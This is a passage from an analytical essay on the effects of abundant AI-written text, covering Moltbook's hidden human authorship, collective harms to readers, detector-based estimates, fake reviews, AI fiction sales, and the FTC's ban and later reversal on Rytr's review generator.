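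People probably had a large influence on many of the posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure this influence from the timing of posts. The site's agents normally activate on a schedule, at intervals of four hours or more, so an agent should post fairly regularly unless its owner keeps prompting it. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by their average. For example, gaps of 4, 5, 5 and 6 hours give 0.14, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours have the same average but give 1.39.

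Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign that they were running by themselves. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human influence, and the rest were unclear. Li traced six of the most widespread themes, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages are rough because an owner can prompt an agent at odd hours without writing its posts, or write posts himself and schedule them. Li found no significant link between irregular timing and signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional language. Accounts that posted irregularly came back first after a 44-hour shutdown, but owners had to reconnect their agents, so this may only show that those accounts had attentive owners.

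WBUR (2026) calls hidden human control on Moltbook an ironic inverse of ordinary social media, where bots pose as people. If a man writes a post about what it is like to be switched off and publishes it on Moltbook under an agent's name, he misleads readers in the same way as a bot that claims to be a nurse. The site's rule leads readers to expect an AI author, and he relies on that expectation to make his post more interesting. The same post would be harmless in a science-fiction magazine. So people can object to false authorship without thinking that machines write worse than humans.

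The belief can also matter a good deal. Some visitors took the posts as evidence of what AI systems do when nobody directs them, and Li mentions a cryptocurrency that rose by 1,800% amid the excitement. The agents are unlikely to have a complaint about unfairness, but their owners might if they followed the rule and got less attention than owners who broke it.

An owner who only tells his agent to write something about consciousness is harder to judge. Every agent on Moltbook follows instructions that a person gave it, an arrangement that *When Agents Talk* (2026) calls "delegated agency". Moltbook would have to decide how much prompting makes a post the person's rather than the agent's, much as LessWrong has to decide how much AI editing makes an essay the model's. Moltbook would also have trouble enforcing its decision, because a person can complete by hand the automated test that agents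 must pass before posting.

Moltbook changed its terms after Meta bought it. DigitalToday reports that the old terms made the AI responsible for what it posted, while the new ones make users fully responsible for their agents. If an agent defames someone, that person can now at least argue that the agent's owner accepted responsibility, but visitors still can't tell which posts humans wrote.

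## Effects on readers when there is a great deal of AI text

A publisher who adds one labelled AI story to an online bookshop barely affects how long readers take to find a good book. If thousands of publishers each add hundreds, readers may have to search much longer. This would be a collective harm, which many acts cause together although each makes little or no difference alone. It can happen even if every text is honest and follows the site's rules.

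NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* puts the number of new e-books on Amazon at about 120,000 a month in late 2022 and 300,000 a month in late 2025. Suppose a reader would enjoy 10,000 of a month's new books, picks samples at random, and spends five minutes on each. She needs about 12 samples, or an hour, to find one she enjoys among 120,000 books, and about 30 samples, or two and a half hours, if the total rises to 300,000 but the number she would enjoy stays the same.

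One more book that she wouldn't enjoy adds about 0.03 seconds to her search, which is too little for her to notice. But if a million readers searched the same way, the book would add more than eight hours to their combined search time.

How long she has to search depends on the share of books she would enjoy, not on the total. If the extra 180,000 books included 15,000 that suited her, she would search for no longer than before and have more to choose from. Readers also rarely pick at random. Rankings, reviews and friends' advice save them most of this searching, as long as those remain reliable.

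### Who is to blame for a collective harm?

In 1975 the British philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each eating a bowl of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. On the next, each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can say he made no noticeable difference to anyone.

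Glover replied that we should count small harms as fractions instead of rounding them down to zero. A bandit who takes a hundredth of each of 100 lunches has done as much harm as one who takes a whole lunch. On this view, the publisher of the unwanted book has taken eight hours from readers in total, even though no reader lost a noticeable amount of time.

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if its own effects are too small to notice. It is hard to decide which acts belong to the set. If it includes every AI-written text, the woman who dictated an honest kettle review shares the blame with someone who posts thousands of worthless ones.

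Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, thinks many such cases have a threshold. Suppose a magazine editor can read 1,000 stories a month and closes submissions if more arrive. Most stories don't affect her decision, but each sender risks sending the one that does. Critics reply that the risk may be much smaller than it looks, because an editor can work an extra weekend, or may already be so far over her limit that one fewer story wouldn't help.

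The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that someone who drives a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday does nothing wrong by contributing to climate change. He thought governments had to solve the problem and individuals should press them to do it. Similarly, an online bookshop can limit uploads or improve its rankings, but one publisher's restraint would achieve very little.

Glover's reply seems the most useful for AI text, because each addition has a small effect that we can compare with its benefits. An honest review of a kettle that has no reviews yet probably saves shoppers time. Glover's reply also makes blame depend on quantity. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an author who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names. On the figures above, a million readers would lose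 about 1,700 hours in total to 200 unwanted novels. But the author also reportedly sold around 50,000 copies, so some people presumably wanted them. The bookshop is still responsible too, since it can reduce the time lost for all readers at once.

### How much text is AI-written?

Researchers usually estimate how much online text is AI-written with a detector, a program that predicts from a text's wording whether a model wrote it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, use a sample of 5.1 million public webpages to estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of such pages contained text that a model had written or edited. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives only 10% for English-language pages in July, even though Visokay and colleagues find that AI text is more common in English than in other languages.

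Both teams relied on the same free detector from a company called Pangram. Pew Research Center counted the pages that it flagged. Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector for English pages, corrected for both detectors' mistakes, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The correction can matter a lot. If a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, wrongly flags a share *a* of human-written ones and catches a share *s* of AI-written ones, the true share of AI pages is:

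(*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of all pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages. The true share of AI pages is about 10% if the detector catches 90% of them, but about 18% if it catches only half. Researchers can measure how much a detector catches on texts whose origin they know, but it may catch less on the open web.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small local businesses, and on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites. These figures don't measure how much AI text people read. 404 Media reports that Pangram tried to measure what people see by analysing roughly a million posts that users of its browser extension had come across. The data suggest that people often see AI writing on LinkedIn and X. But people who install a tool for detecting AI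 text, and agree to share its results, may not be typical readers.

### AI-written reviews and fake reviews

A review can be AI-written without being fake, or fake without being AI-written, and many estimates make it easy to confuse the two.

*Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) covers 30,000 reviews of 500 bestselling products. Spero runs Pangram, which sells AI detectors and so benefits from concern about AI text. Pangram's detector flagged 909 of the reviews, and 93% of those had Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge. Spero concludes that the badge is no longer a reliable sign of trust. A seller can get the badge by refunding an accomplice, but most of the flagged reviews could also have come from real customers who wanted help with the wording. Spero also wrongly describes AI-generated reviews as illegal under US law. The US rule doesn't ban AI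 text as such.

The Transparency Company, which looks for fake reviews, counted likely fakes and AI-written reviews separately. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, it examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. It judged nearly 14% of them, about 10 million, likely to be fake, and was highly confident that AI had written all or part of 2.3 million. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the likely fakes. Unless the company's software missed a great deal of AI text, people wrote most of the fakes.

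Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, did not use detectors. They studied 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where people review companies. Some of these reviews are "verified", which means Trustpilot has linked them to a confirmed transaction or experience. The researchers compared verified and unverified reviews in the seven days before and after OpenAI cut its prices or released new models. If people use new models to write fake reviews, the unverified reviews should change more than the verified ones.

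Unverified reviews became slightly more negative compared with verified ones. Their average rating fell by 0.017 stars, and their share of one-star ratings rose by about a third of a percentage point. New models drove the change rather than price cuts, which makes sense because a review of average length already cost a tiny fraction of a cent to generate.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms are using AI to attack competitors. But real customers with a complaint might also find it easier to write when a better model comes out, and the study can't distinguish their reviews from a rival's. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and it may have removed more fake praise than fake complaints. The study measures changes around particular dates, so it can't show how many reviews are AI-written in total.

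### Can readers tell the difference?

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 British adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half came from Amazon, and OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rest, with instructions to vary the length, use slang and make occasional spelling mistakes. People classified 50.8% of the reviews correctly, barely better than chance. They mistook 64% of the generated reviews for real ones and 34% of the real ones for generated ones. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, and more confident people were no more accurate.

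The higher a review's star rating, the more often people called it fake, whether it was real or AI-generated. Someone who distrusted all enthusiastic reviews but could not recognise AI writing would produce much the same pattern.

Seven language models did no better on the same reviews, with accuracies from 36% to 50%. One, Grok-3, classified every review as real. These were general models from early 2025, not purpose-built detectors, so the result is weak evidence of what the best software can do in December 2026. Short texts give any detector less evidence, though, and the average Trustpilot review has only 33 words.

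The experiment also treated every review from Amazon as authentic. Sellers may have paid people to write some of them, and a participant who called one of those fake was correct that it was dishonest, even though AI hadn't written it. So the experiment tested whether people can recognise a model's writing, which is a different skill from recognising a dishonest review.

Some readers are better at identifying AI text. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%, but also describes one in which people who wrote with language models every day identified AI non-fiction with high accuracy. Meng and colleagues found no such advantage among people who said they knew language models well. Perhaps a 30-word kettle review contains too few clues, or occasional chats with a model teach people less than writing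 with it daily.

### Which reviewers lose readers' trust

Readers who can't reliably identify AI text may still penalise reviews that sound like it. *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content* (Knight, Bart and Yang, 2025) covers 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of camera equipment. After ChatGPT's release, reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written got fewer "useful" or "helpful" votes. The difference was about 0.17 standard deviations on Yelp and 0.14 on Amazon, after allowing for factors such as length and star rating.

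Careless reviewers might be more likely to use AI, so the researchers also compared the same Yelp reviewers before and after ChatGPT came out. Ordinary reviewers lost votes as the detector flagged more of their writing, but reviewers with an "Elite" badge, which Yelp's staff award for frequent and good reviews, did not. The researchers knew reviewers only by first name, last initial and town, so the matching was rough. On Amazon, the same comparison included too few people to give a clear result.

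The detector, ZeroGPT, is a bigger problem. It flagged about 1.5% of Yelp reviews before ChatGPT existed and about 2.3% in July 2023. If its false-alarm rate stayed the same, people had written roughly two-thirds of the reviews it flagged that July. Yelp users hadn't penalised flagged reviews before ChatGPT's release, so the style alone doesn't explain the lost votes. Some of the penalty may therefore have fallen on people who wrote their own reviews but sounded like a chatbot.

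An experiment by the same researchers suggests that readers mainly worry about fakery. The researchers showed 587 people real Yelp reviews and varied the description of who had written them. People rated a review about 1.3 points less authentic on a seven-point scale if they thought ChatGPT had written it, and 0.7 points less if they thought a customer had written it and ChatGPT had edited it. These penalties mostly disappeared when the researchers added that the review was based on a "verified in-person experience". The main analysis left out people who didn't believe this, so it may exaggerate how much verification would help on a real site. Still, the experiment suggests that the kettle's owner would gain more from proving she owns the kettle than from rewriting the AI's sentences.

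Votes and ratings of this kind measure what readers think of a review, but not whether people who relied on it bought a worse camera or chose a worse restaurant.

### What fake reviews cost buyers

In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues asked 10,000 people in the UK to choose one of five equally priced products, such as headphones, on a site resembling Amazon. Participants had a chance of receiving the product they chose. The consumer group Which? had rated one of the five a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but participants couldn't see those ratings.

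Inflating the bad product's star rating made people 5.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, a 55% increase. Adding fake written praise raised its share by about another 6 points. To measure the loss to shoppers, the researchers gave 1,000 other people accurate information about each product and asked what they would pay for it. The inflated stars and fake text together cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar spent. People who shopped online more often were affected more, so experience doesn't seem to protect them. A warning with tips on spotting fakes cut the loss by 44%.

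The researchers adapted these fake reviews from reviews on Amazon, without using AI. They also tested sloppy versions, in which a reviewer might admit to having been paid, and these had similar effects. If shoppers fall for reviews that bad, better-written ones may not do much more harm. AI might mainly make fakes cheaper and more numerous, which this experiment didn't test. The experiment also used fake reviews only to promote a bad product, and fake praise for a good one might not cause this kind of loss.

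Fake reviews can lead people to buy bad products, and can also make them distrust honest reviews. *Misinformation and Mistrust* tries to separate these two harms. It combines data on Amazon products whose sellers bought fake reviews with a survey of how common shoppers think fakes are, then simulates a market without fake reviews. It finds that fake reviews hurt shoppers, mostly through worse purchases rather than lost trust, and move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones.

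Many shoppers may not have lost trust in online reviews. In a January survey of more than 1,000 US consumers, reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), 84% said they trusted online product reviews, and 33% said they trusted them more than they had two years earlier. A marketing company paid for the survey. Even if the figures are right, they aren't wholly reassuring, because Akesson and colleagues found that fake reviews cost trusting shoppers more than sceptical ones.

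### Fiction when readers don't know who wrote it

A novel doesn't need to be an accurate record of anything, so the quality of the writing matters more. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) describes a blind comparison in which three AI models and writers with graduate training imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, experts preferred the AI passages for their imitation of the style and, by a smaller margin, for the quality of their writing. But the passages were at most 450 words long, so the comparison can't show whether a model can sustain a plot for 300 pages.

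Readers judge a text differently when they are told who wrote it, even if what they are told is false. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin (2025) showed 556 people passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident in many styles, alongside imitations by GPT-4. The passages had correct labels, swapped labels or none. The labels shifted people's preferences by about 14 percentage points towards the version labelled human. AI models acting as judges were even more biased towards the human label.

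Readers' opinions of a story may differ from their behavior. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson (2025) gave people the beginning of an AI-written story and told only some that an AI had written it. Those who were told rated it lower, but were willing to give up about as much time and money to read the ending as those who thought a human had written it. They may have wanted to know what happened next while wishing a person had written it.

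Amazon's customers have in effect taken part in a much larger blind test, buying novels that didn't disclose whether AI had helped to write them. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a detector on the full text of 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, and matched them with sales records. Books in which the detector flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-written made up 20% of the sample but only 12% of sales around their launch. By the second quarter of 2026, such books accounted for about a fifth of sales in that quarter. They sell worse on average, but many people buy them. Sales also depend on price, covers and advertising, and buyers pay before they know whether they will enjoy a book.

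### Does AI help make stories more alike?

AI can improve each story while making the collection less varied. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write eight-sentence stories, and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Other people rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative and better written, and the least creative writers improved most. But the stories with AI ideas were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote without AI.

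Someone who reads only one of the stories gains from this, but someone who reads 50 may get bored. Each writer was right that the AI's idea would improve her own story, so nobody had a reason to refuse it. The harm is collective and involves no deception or poor work. It may be smaller for novels, since a novelist makes thousands of choices after getting the first idea, and writers today can choose among many models.

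A different problem in commercial fiction may be that successful AI books borrow from particular earlier books, rather than just repeating common phrases. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for rare expressions, meaning those that appear in at most five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Among top-selling books, those with substantial AI text contained more of these expressions than those with no AI text, and the highest-earning AI-heavy books contained the most. This doesn't show that the borrowed phrases caused the sales.

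Lerman and colleagues also measured how similar each company's Trustpilot reviews were to one another, and found no significant change after new models or price cuts. They looked at only a week either side of each event, so they could have missed a gradual change.

### Do readers gain from having more books?

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, think readers benefit slightly from books with AI text. They checked over 50,000 e-books for AI text and used the number of ratings to estimate how much people read them. More than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. These books had fewer readers and lower star ratings on average, but there were so many of them that the number of moderately good books rose. The researchers estimate that these books increased consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about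 7% in 2025.

Their method probably leaves out the time readers spend searching. In the simplest version of their model, the surplus is proportional to ln(1 + Σ*e*^δ), where δ measures each book's appeal and the sum is over all books. Since *e*^δ is always positive, adding even a very bad book increases the surplus. The same is true of the more elaborate version they use for the estimate. A reader who looks through 30 samples instead of 12 loses time that the formula doesn't subtract. The 7% is better understood as the gain to readers who can find the books they want.

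Some of the benefit goes to people who might not have written a book otherwise. Reimers and Waldfogel find that inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had few readers, are the most likely to use AI. Differences between authors explain most of the gap between AI and human books, since only a little over a third of the gap remained when the researchers compared books by the same author. They also find that authors who were active before language models released more books after 2023.

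Those authors may still be earning less from each book. Chakrabarty and colleagues find that between 2023 and 2025, launch revenue per selling book fell in six of the eight genres they studied. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in all of them except fantasy and horror, where it rose by 35%. AI text appeared latest and was least common in that genre. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales from human authors, though demand for particular genres could have changed for other reasons.

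The same researchers report that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew 9-fold. This comparison is less convincing because their sample includes only books published since January 2023, so the number on sale would have risen steeply even if authors had kept publishing at the same rate.

An author who loses sales to a book that readers like better has lost to competition, which usually wrongs nobody. She has a stronger complaint if the rival book's publisher invented a human author to attract readers who wanted a book by a person. Many AI stories don't compete for shop space, because people ask a chatbot for them and are their only readers.

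### Editors and moderators

Readers are partly protected from the large amount of AI text because other people sort through it first. *Clarkesworld*, an American science-fiction magazine that pays by the word and charges nothing to submit, stopped accepting new stories on 20 February 2023. It had received about 500 machine-written submissions that month and about 700 others. Its editor, Neil Clarke, said that the AI stories were poor and that many senders seemed to be following online advice about making easy money. The magazine reopened to submissions in March.

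Rejecting 500 stories takes nearly 17 hours, even at two minutes each. Writers who sent the other 700 stories also wait longer for an answer, and people who hadn't yet submitted couldn't do so until the magazine reopened. Clarke was reluctant to charge a fee or block submissions from particular countries, because either could exclude honest writers. A fee of a few dollars could keep out a new writer in a poorer country, though it would hardly trouble a successful American novelist.

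Forum moderators have a similar problem with shorter texts. They used to be able to delete a thousand identical advertisements at once. Now a model can write a different comment for every page, each mentioning something in the photo or article above it and linking to a game or shop. A moderator has to read each one and decide whether it comes from a spammer or an awkward newcomer. There are more comments to check, each takes longer, and many moderators are volunteers. arXiv's cap on papers is one response to the same pressure.

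A site can save its moderators time by making senders do more, such as proving they bought a product before they review it. That seems fair to real buyers, who have receipts, and it would stop most reviews from invented buyers. An equivalent for stories is harder to think of, because a writer has no similar proof that she wrote the story.

### Honest writers under suspicion

Readers who suspect AI text also suspect people who didn't use it. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 reviews on a page are AI-written, and a shopper makes mistakes at the same rate as the people Meng and colleagues tested. She would identify about 11 of the 30, but wrongly suspect about 332 of the other 970. Around 97% of the reviews she suspected would be human. She would probably suspect fewer reviews in practice, because participants in the experiment knew they were looking for fakes. Even a detector that caught 90% of AI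 reviews and wrongly flagged only 1% of human ones would be wrong about roughly a quarter of the reviews it flagged on this page.

Detectors may wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged more than half. Detectors have changed a great deal since then, so this result doesn't show that current ones are as bad, but it is a good reason to test them on non-native speakers' writing before using them to reject anyone's work. ABC News reports that some non-native speakers use AI to get the language in their reviews right, so such a writer might face suspicion whether or not she used AI.

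"AI-generated" has also become a way to insult dull writing. Dibia examined 863 critical reviews of 78 bestselling books on Amazon, using a language model to score how strongly each suggested that an AI had written the book. About 4% clearly suggested it. The share was nearly 6% for gardening books and 35% for books about generative AI, though the latter figure came from only 37 reviews. Some reviewers gave evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or passages that looked like pasted chatbot replies. Others seemed to mean only that the book was shallow or formulaic. Dibia didn't test whether any of the books were AI-written, so the figures show only how often reviewers suspected it.

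A mistaken accusation of using AI can harm an author much more than a bad review can. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that in 2026 the publisher Hachette dropped *Shy Girl*, a horror novel, after an outside analysis attributed most of its text to AI. A publisher can ask the author for drafts and notes before acting on such an analysis. A shopper who skips an honest review because it sounds like ChatGPT can't check in this way, and the reviewer will probably never know it was skipped.

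## Judging the tool instead of the text

Neither shoppers nor detectors can reliably spot fake reviews, so some consumer groups would rather prevent them by acting against the companies that sell the software. In a comment on the case of Rytr, a US company with an AI writing tool, the Consumer Federation of America (2024) and two other groups argued that it was more efficient to "cut this tool off at the root" than to pursue each customer. In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr from selling review generators, but it reversed its decision a year later. No court ruled on whether a company is responsible for what its customers might do with a tool, but the commissioners explained in detail when they thought it was.

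### What Rytr sold

Rytr's customers could choose from 43 kinds of draft, including emails, blog posts, "Story Plot" and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, customers paid $9 a month for 100,000 characters or $29 for unlimited text. To get a review, a customer entered a name and a title or some keywords, then chose a tone, such as "convincing" or "critical", and a level of creativity. The tool produced up to three versions, which the customer could copy and post elsewhere.

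The drafts contained details that the users hadn't supplied. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and got a review about a dog that now shed less and had a shinier coat. Another entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", and got a review written as if by a roofer who had used the company for over two years, had tried many others, and found the prices good and the staff friendly.

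Some subscribers generated far more reviews than they could have written from experience. The FTC counted 24 subscribers with over 10,000 drafts each, 114 with over 1,000 and 630 with over 100. One subscriber generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another generated more than 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or about 53 an hour around the clock. A third signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. The FTC did not allege that anyone had posted any of these drafts.

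### The ban and its reversal

The FTC accused Rytr of breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive shoppers. It also alleged that selling the tool was itself unfair, because the tool was likely to cause substantial harm that shoppers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh.

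Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 16 December 2024 banned Rytr for 20 years from selling or promoting any service dedicated to, or advertised as, generating reviews or testimonials. Rytr had already withdrawn the feature and could go on selling its other tools. The Consumer Federation of America found that one of them, "Quora Answer", would still write reviews, and wanted the order to make Rytr block requests that were clearly for reviews in bulk. The FTC declined to add this requirement. The FTC (2024) told critics that the case was narrow and that it had not concluded that every company with a review generator was breaking the law.

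The two commissioners who voted against the ban, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, each wrote a dissent. Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the agency voted 2–0 to set the ban aside.

### The case for the ban

The FTC and its supporters argued roughly as follows.

1. The tool adds specific details that the customer didn't supply.
2. A review with invented details is false for almost anyone who posts it.
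3. Some customers generated thousands of reviews, which fits no honest use.
4. So the tool's likeliest use is to produce fake reviews.
5. A cheap and unlimited supply of fake reviews harms shoppers and honest sellers.
6. A company shouldn't sell a tool whose likeliest use is harmful, unless the benefits are greater.

The FTC supported the first premise with four drafts. It didn't report how often the tool invented details, or whether the lowest creativity setting reduced this. But an input like "dog shampoo" contains no facts about a dog, so the tool probably usually invented details when the input was that short.

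The second premise depends on people posting the drafts unchanged. Consumer Reports (2024), which tests products and campaigns for shoppers, thinks Rytr encouraged this. Rytr's website listed four steps for creating a review, and none of them was editing. Consumer Reports also points out that Rytr marketed its services to businesses. A business that writes its own customer reviews has no experience as a customer to add to a draft.

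The third premise is harder to assess, because most customers may have been honest even if most of the drafts weren't. Rytr earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023. That equals nearly 11,000 subscribers if they all paid $29 every month, and more if some paid less. The 630 who each generated over 100 drafts were therefore probably a small minority. But the FTC's figures imply that the 24 heaviest users together generated at least 342,000 drafts. If 10,000 other customers had each drafted two honest reviews, those would make up less than 6% of the combined total. Even Holyoak accepted in a footnote that the high-volume users' reviews seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them.

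Good evidence supports the fifth premise in general, such as the shopping experiment by Akesson and colleagues, but the FTC had no estimate of how much Rytr added to the problem. Rytr could also say that its customers would otherwise have used a different tool, but the marketing firm could make the same excuse by saying that a competitor would have posted an equally false review.

### The case against it

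The dissents appear in full in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). Holyoak mainly disputed the unfairness charge, and Ferguson mainly disputed the charge of supplying the means to deceive, but their arguments complement each other.

1. A draft isn't a published claim, so Rytr told shoppers nothing.
2. Customers can correct a draft before they post it.
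3. Honest reviewers save time, and shoppers get reviews that nobody would otherwise have written.
4. So the tool has a legitimate use.
5. A company that sells a tool with a legitimate use isn't responsible when customers misuse it, unless it knows or has reason to know that they will.
6. The FTC didn't show that Rytr knew of any misuse, or that there had been any.

The first premise is right. Nobody has told shoppers anything until somebody posts the draft. This shows that Rytr didn't lie to shoppers, but the FTC had accused it of helping other people lie.

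In support of the second premise, Holyoak asked why Rytr would offer three versions to compare if it expected customers to post them blindly. Holyoak also suggested that false details could be useful. A dog owner might see shedding mentioned in a draft, remember that her dog has been shedding more, and correct the sentence. This could happen, but a tool could remind her just as well by asking, "Did you notice any change in shedding?" A question wouldn't put anything false in the review if she was in a hurry and posted it without checking. In the roofing example, an honest customer would have to delete nearly everything, and Consumer Reports reasonably wonders what use the draft would be to her.

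The third premise is true of some people, including those who find writing difficult. But they need help wording their own experience, and Rytr's form had little room for it.

Ferguson's best-known argument is that the FTC's reasoning would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since anyone could use these to write a fake review. That would be decisive if the FTC had objected only to the possibility of misuse, but Consumer Reports replies that the agency objected to a design that made deception overwhelmingly likely. Unlike a pencil, the AI tool also supplied details itself, such as the roofer and his two years of experience.

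A closer comparison might be a stationer who sells hotel comment cards already filled in with praise, each in different handwriting, with a blank for the hotel's name. A guest could buy one and cross out whatever wasn't true. But if a hotel bought 10,000, the stationer could not plausibly claim he meant them for guests.

The sixth premise points to a real weakness in the FTC's case. The FTC had Rytr's records and wanted a 20-year ban, so it could be expected to search review sites for some of the drafts, even though it is hard to believe that someone generated 83,000 reviews of moving services and posted none of them.

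### When US law holds a supplier responsible

In 1922 the US Supreme Court considered a clothing company that had falsely labelled its goods as wool. The company said it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the clothes knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, for giving the shops the means to deceive their customers. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which courts and the agency have since applied this principle:

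- *The supplier provides deceptive marketing material.* For example, a manufacturer gives shops a misleading list price, and the shops repeat it to customers.
- *The product is inherently deceptive.* Courts have treated products with no real use except breaking the law in the same way.
- *The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive.* In one case, a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a firm that used it to mislead buyers about who had made its clocks. The clockmaker knew this and did nothing.

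The 2025 order concluded that Rytr fitted none of them. On the first, it reasoned that Rytr hadn't created any deceptive material, and that at most its customers had used the tool to do so. That reasoning would be more convincing if Rytr were a word processor, but in the roofing example the customer typed ten words and the tool added the roofer.

On the second, the order said the FTC's own complaint had acknowledged legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. But the paragraph it cites says only that the tool generated "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", which hardly acknowledges a legitimate use. Elsewhere in the complaint, the FTC alleged that the tool had little or no legitimate use. Ferguson wrote in 2024 that he might have supported the case if that allegation were true.

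On the third point, the order said that the FTC had never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that customers were using the reviews to break the law. Consumer Reports thinks Rytr had reason to know because of the number of reviews customers generated, especially the thousands for a business with the same name as the customer's email address. This is probably the best legal argument against Rytr, but it applies to particular customers, so it is a better reason to make Rytr cut them off than to ban the tool for everyone.

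### Punchboards and video recorders

Much of the dispute was about whether the review tool was more like a punchboard or a video recorder. A punchboard is a board of small holes, each holding a slip of paper, and a customer pays to push out a slip and may win a prize. For decades the FTC pursued companies that made these boards for shops, and courts upheld its orders because the shops used them to run illegal lotteries.

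Video recorders also let people break the law by copying television programmes and selling the tapes. But in 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony responsible for copyright infringement by users of its Betamax recorder, because they could also use it lawfully, to record a programme and watch it later.

Rytr's whole service was more like the recorder, because most of its 43 tools had nothing to do with reviews. Holyoak emphasized this, noting that customers couldn't buy unlimited reviews separately. But Rytr withdrew the review tool and kept selling the rest, so it makes sense to judge that tool on its own. Judged that way, it falls between the recorder and the punchboard. A few people could use it honestly, which isn't true of a punchboard, but its design didn't suit them nearly as well as the recorder suited someone who wanted to watch a film the next day.

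The U.S. Supreme Court took the recorder approach again in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Over about two years, a firm working for music companies had sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion because Cox had kept many of these subscribers connected. The Court reversed the finding that Cox was responsible. It held that a supplier that knows some customers infringe copyright is still liable only if it encourages them to infringe or sells a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use.

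Consumer-protection law is still different, because a supplier's knowledge matters in the FTC's third situation. A company that sells a review generator would therefore be unwise to assume that *Cox* protects it, though it could cite the case as a sign that courts are reluctant to hold suppliers responsible.

### Whether Rytr acted wrongly

Rytr may have done something wrong even if the 2025 order is right about the law. The FTC has to prove its allegations, and its decisions affect companies that weren't involved. Ferguson also worried about free speech, because a ban on a writing tool restricts people who would have used it honestly. These are good reasons for the law to permit some conduct that is still wrong.

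The moral question depends more on what misuse Rytr could have foreseen and how much preventing it would have cost. Consumer Reports compares Rytr to Qchex, a website the FTC successfully sued for letting people create cheques on any bank account number without properly checking that the account was theirs. Consumer Reports wants companies to be responsible only for failing to take precautions that are worth their cost, not for every misuse.

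Rytr could easily have taken such a precaution. A cap of 20 review drafts a month would have affected hardly any honest customers, and would have stopped the customer who generated 39,200. Rytr recorded how many reviews each customer generated, so it could also have questioned the heaviest users. It seems fair to blame Rytr for selling invented reviews without either safeguard, whether or not that broke the law. But the ban went further than it needed to, because it would also have prevented Rytr from selling a capped tool that asked customers what had happened and wrote only that.

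None of this makes the customers less responsible, since two people can each be fully to blame for the same deception.

### The policy reasons for lifting the ban

The FTC's 2025 order also gives reasons that have little to do with Rytr. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The resulting AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Lifting Rytr's ban was the FTC's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

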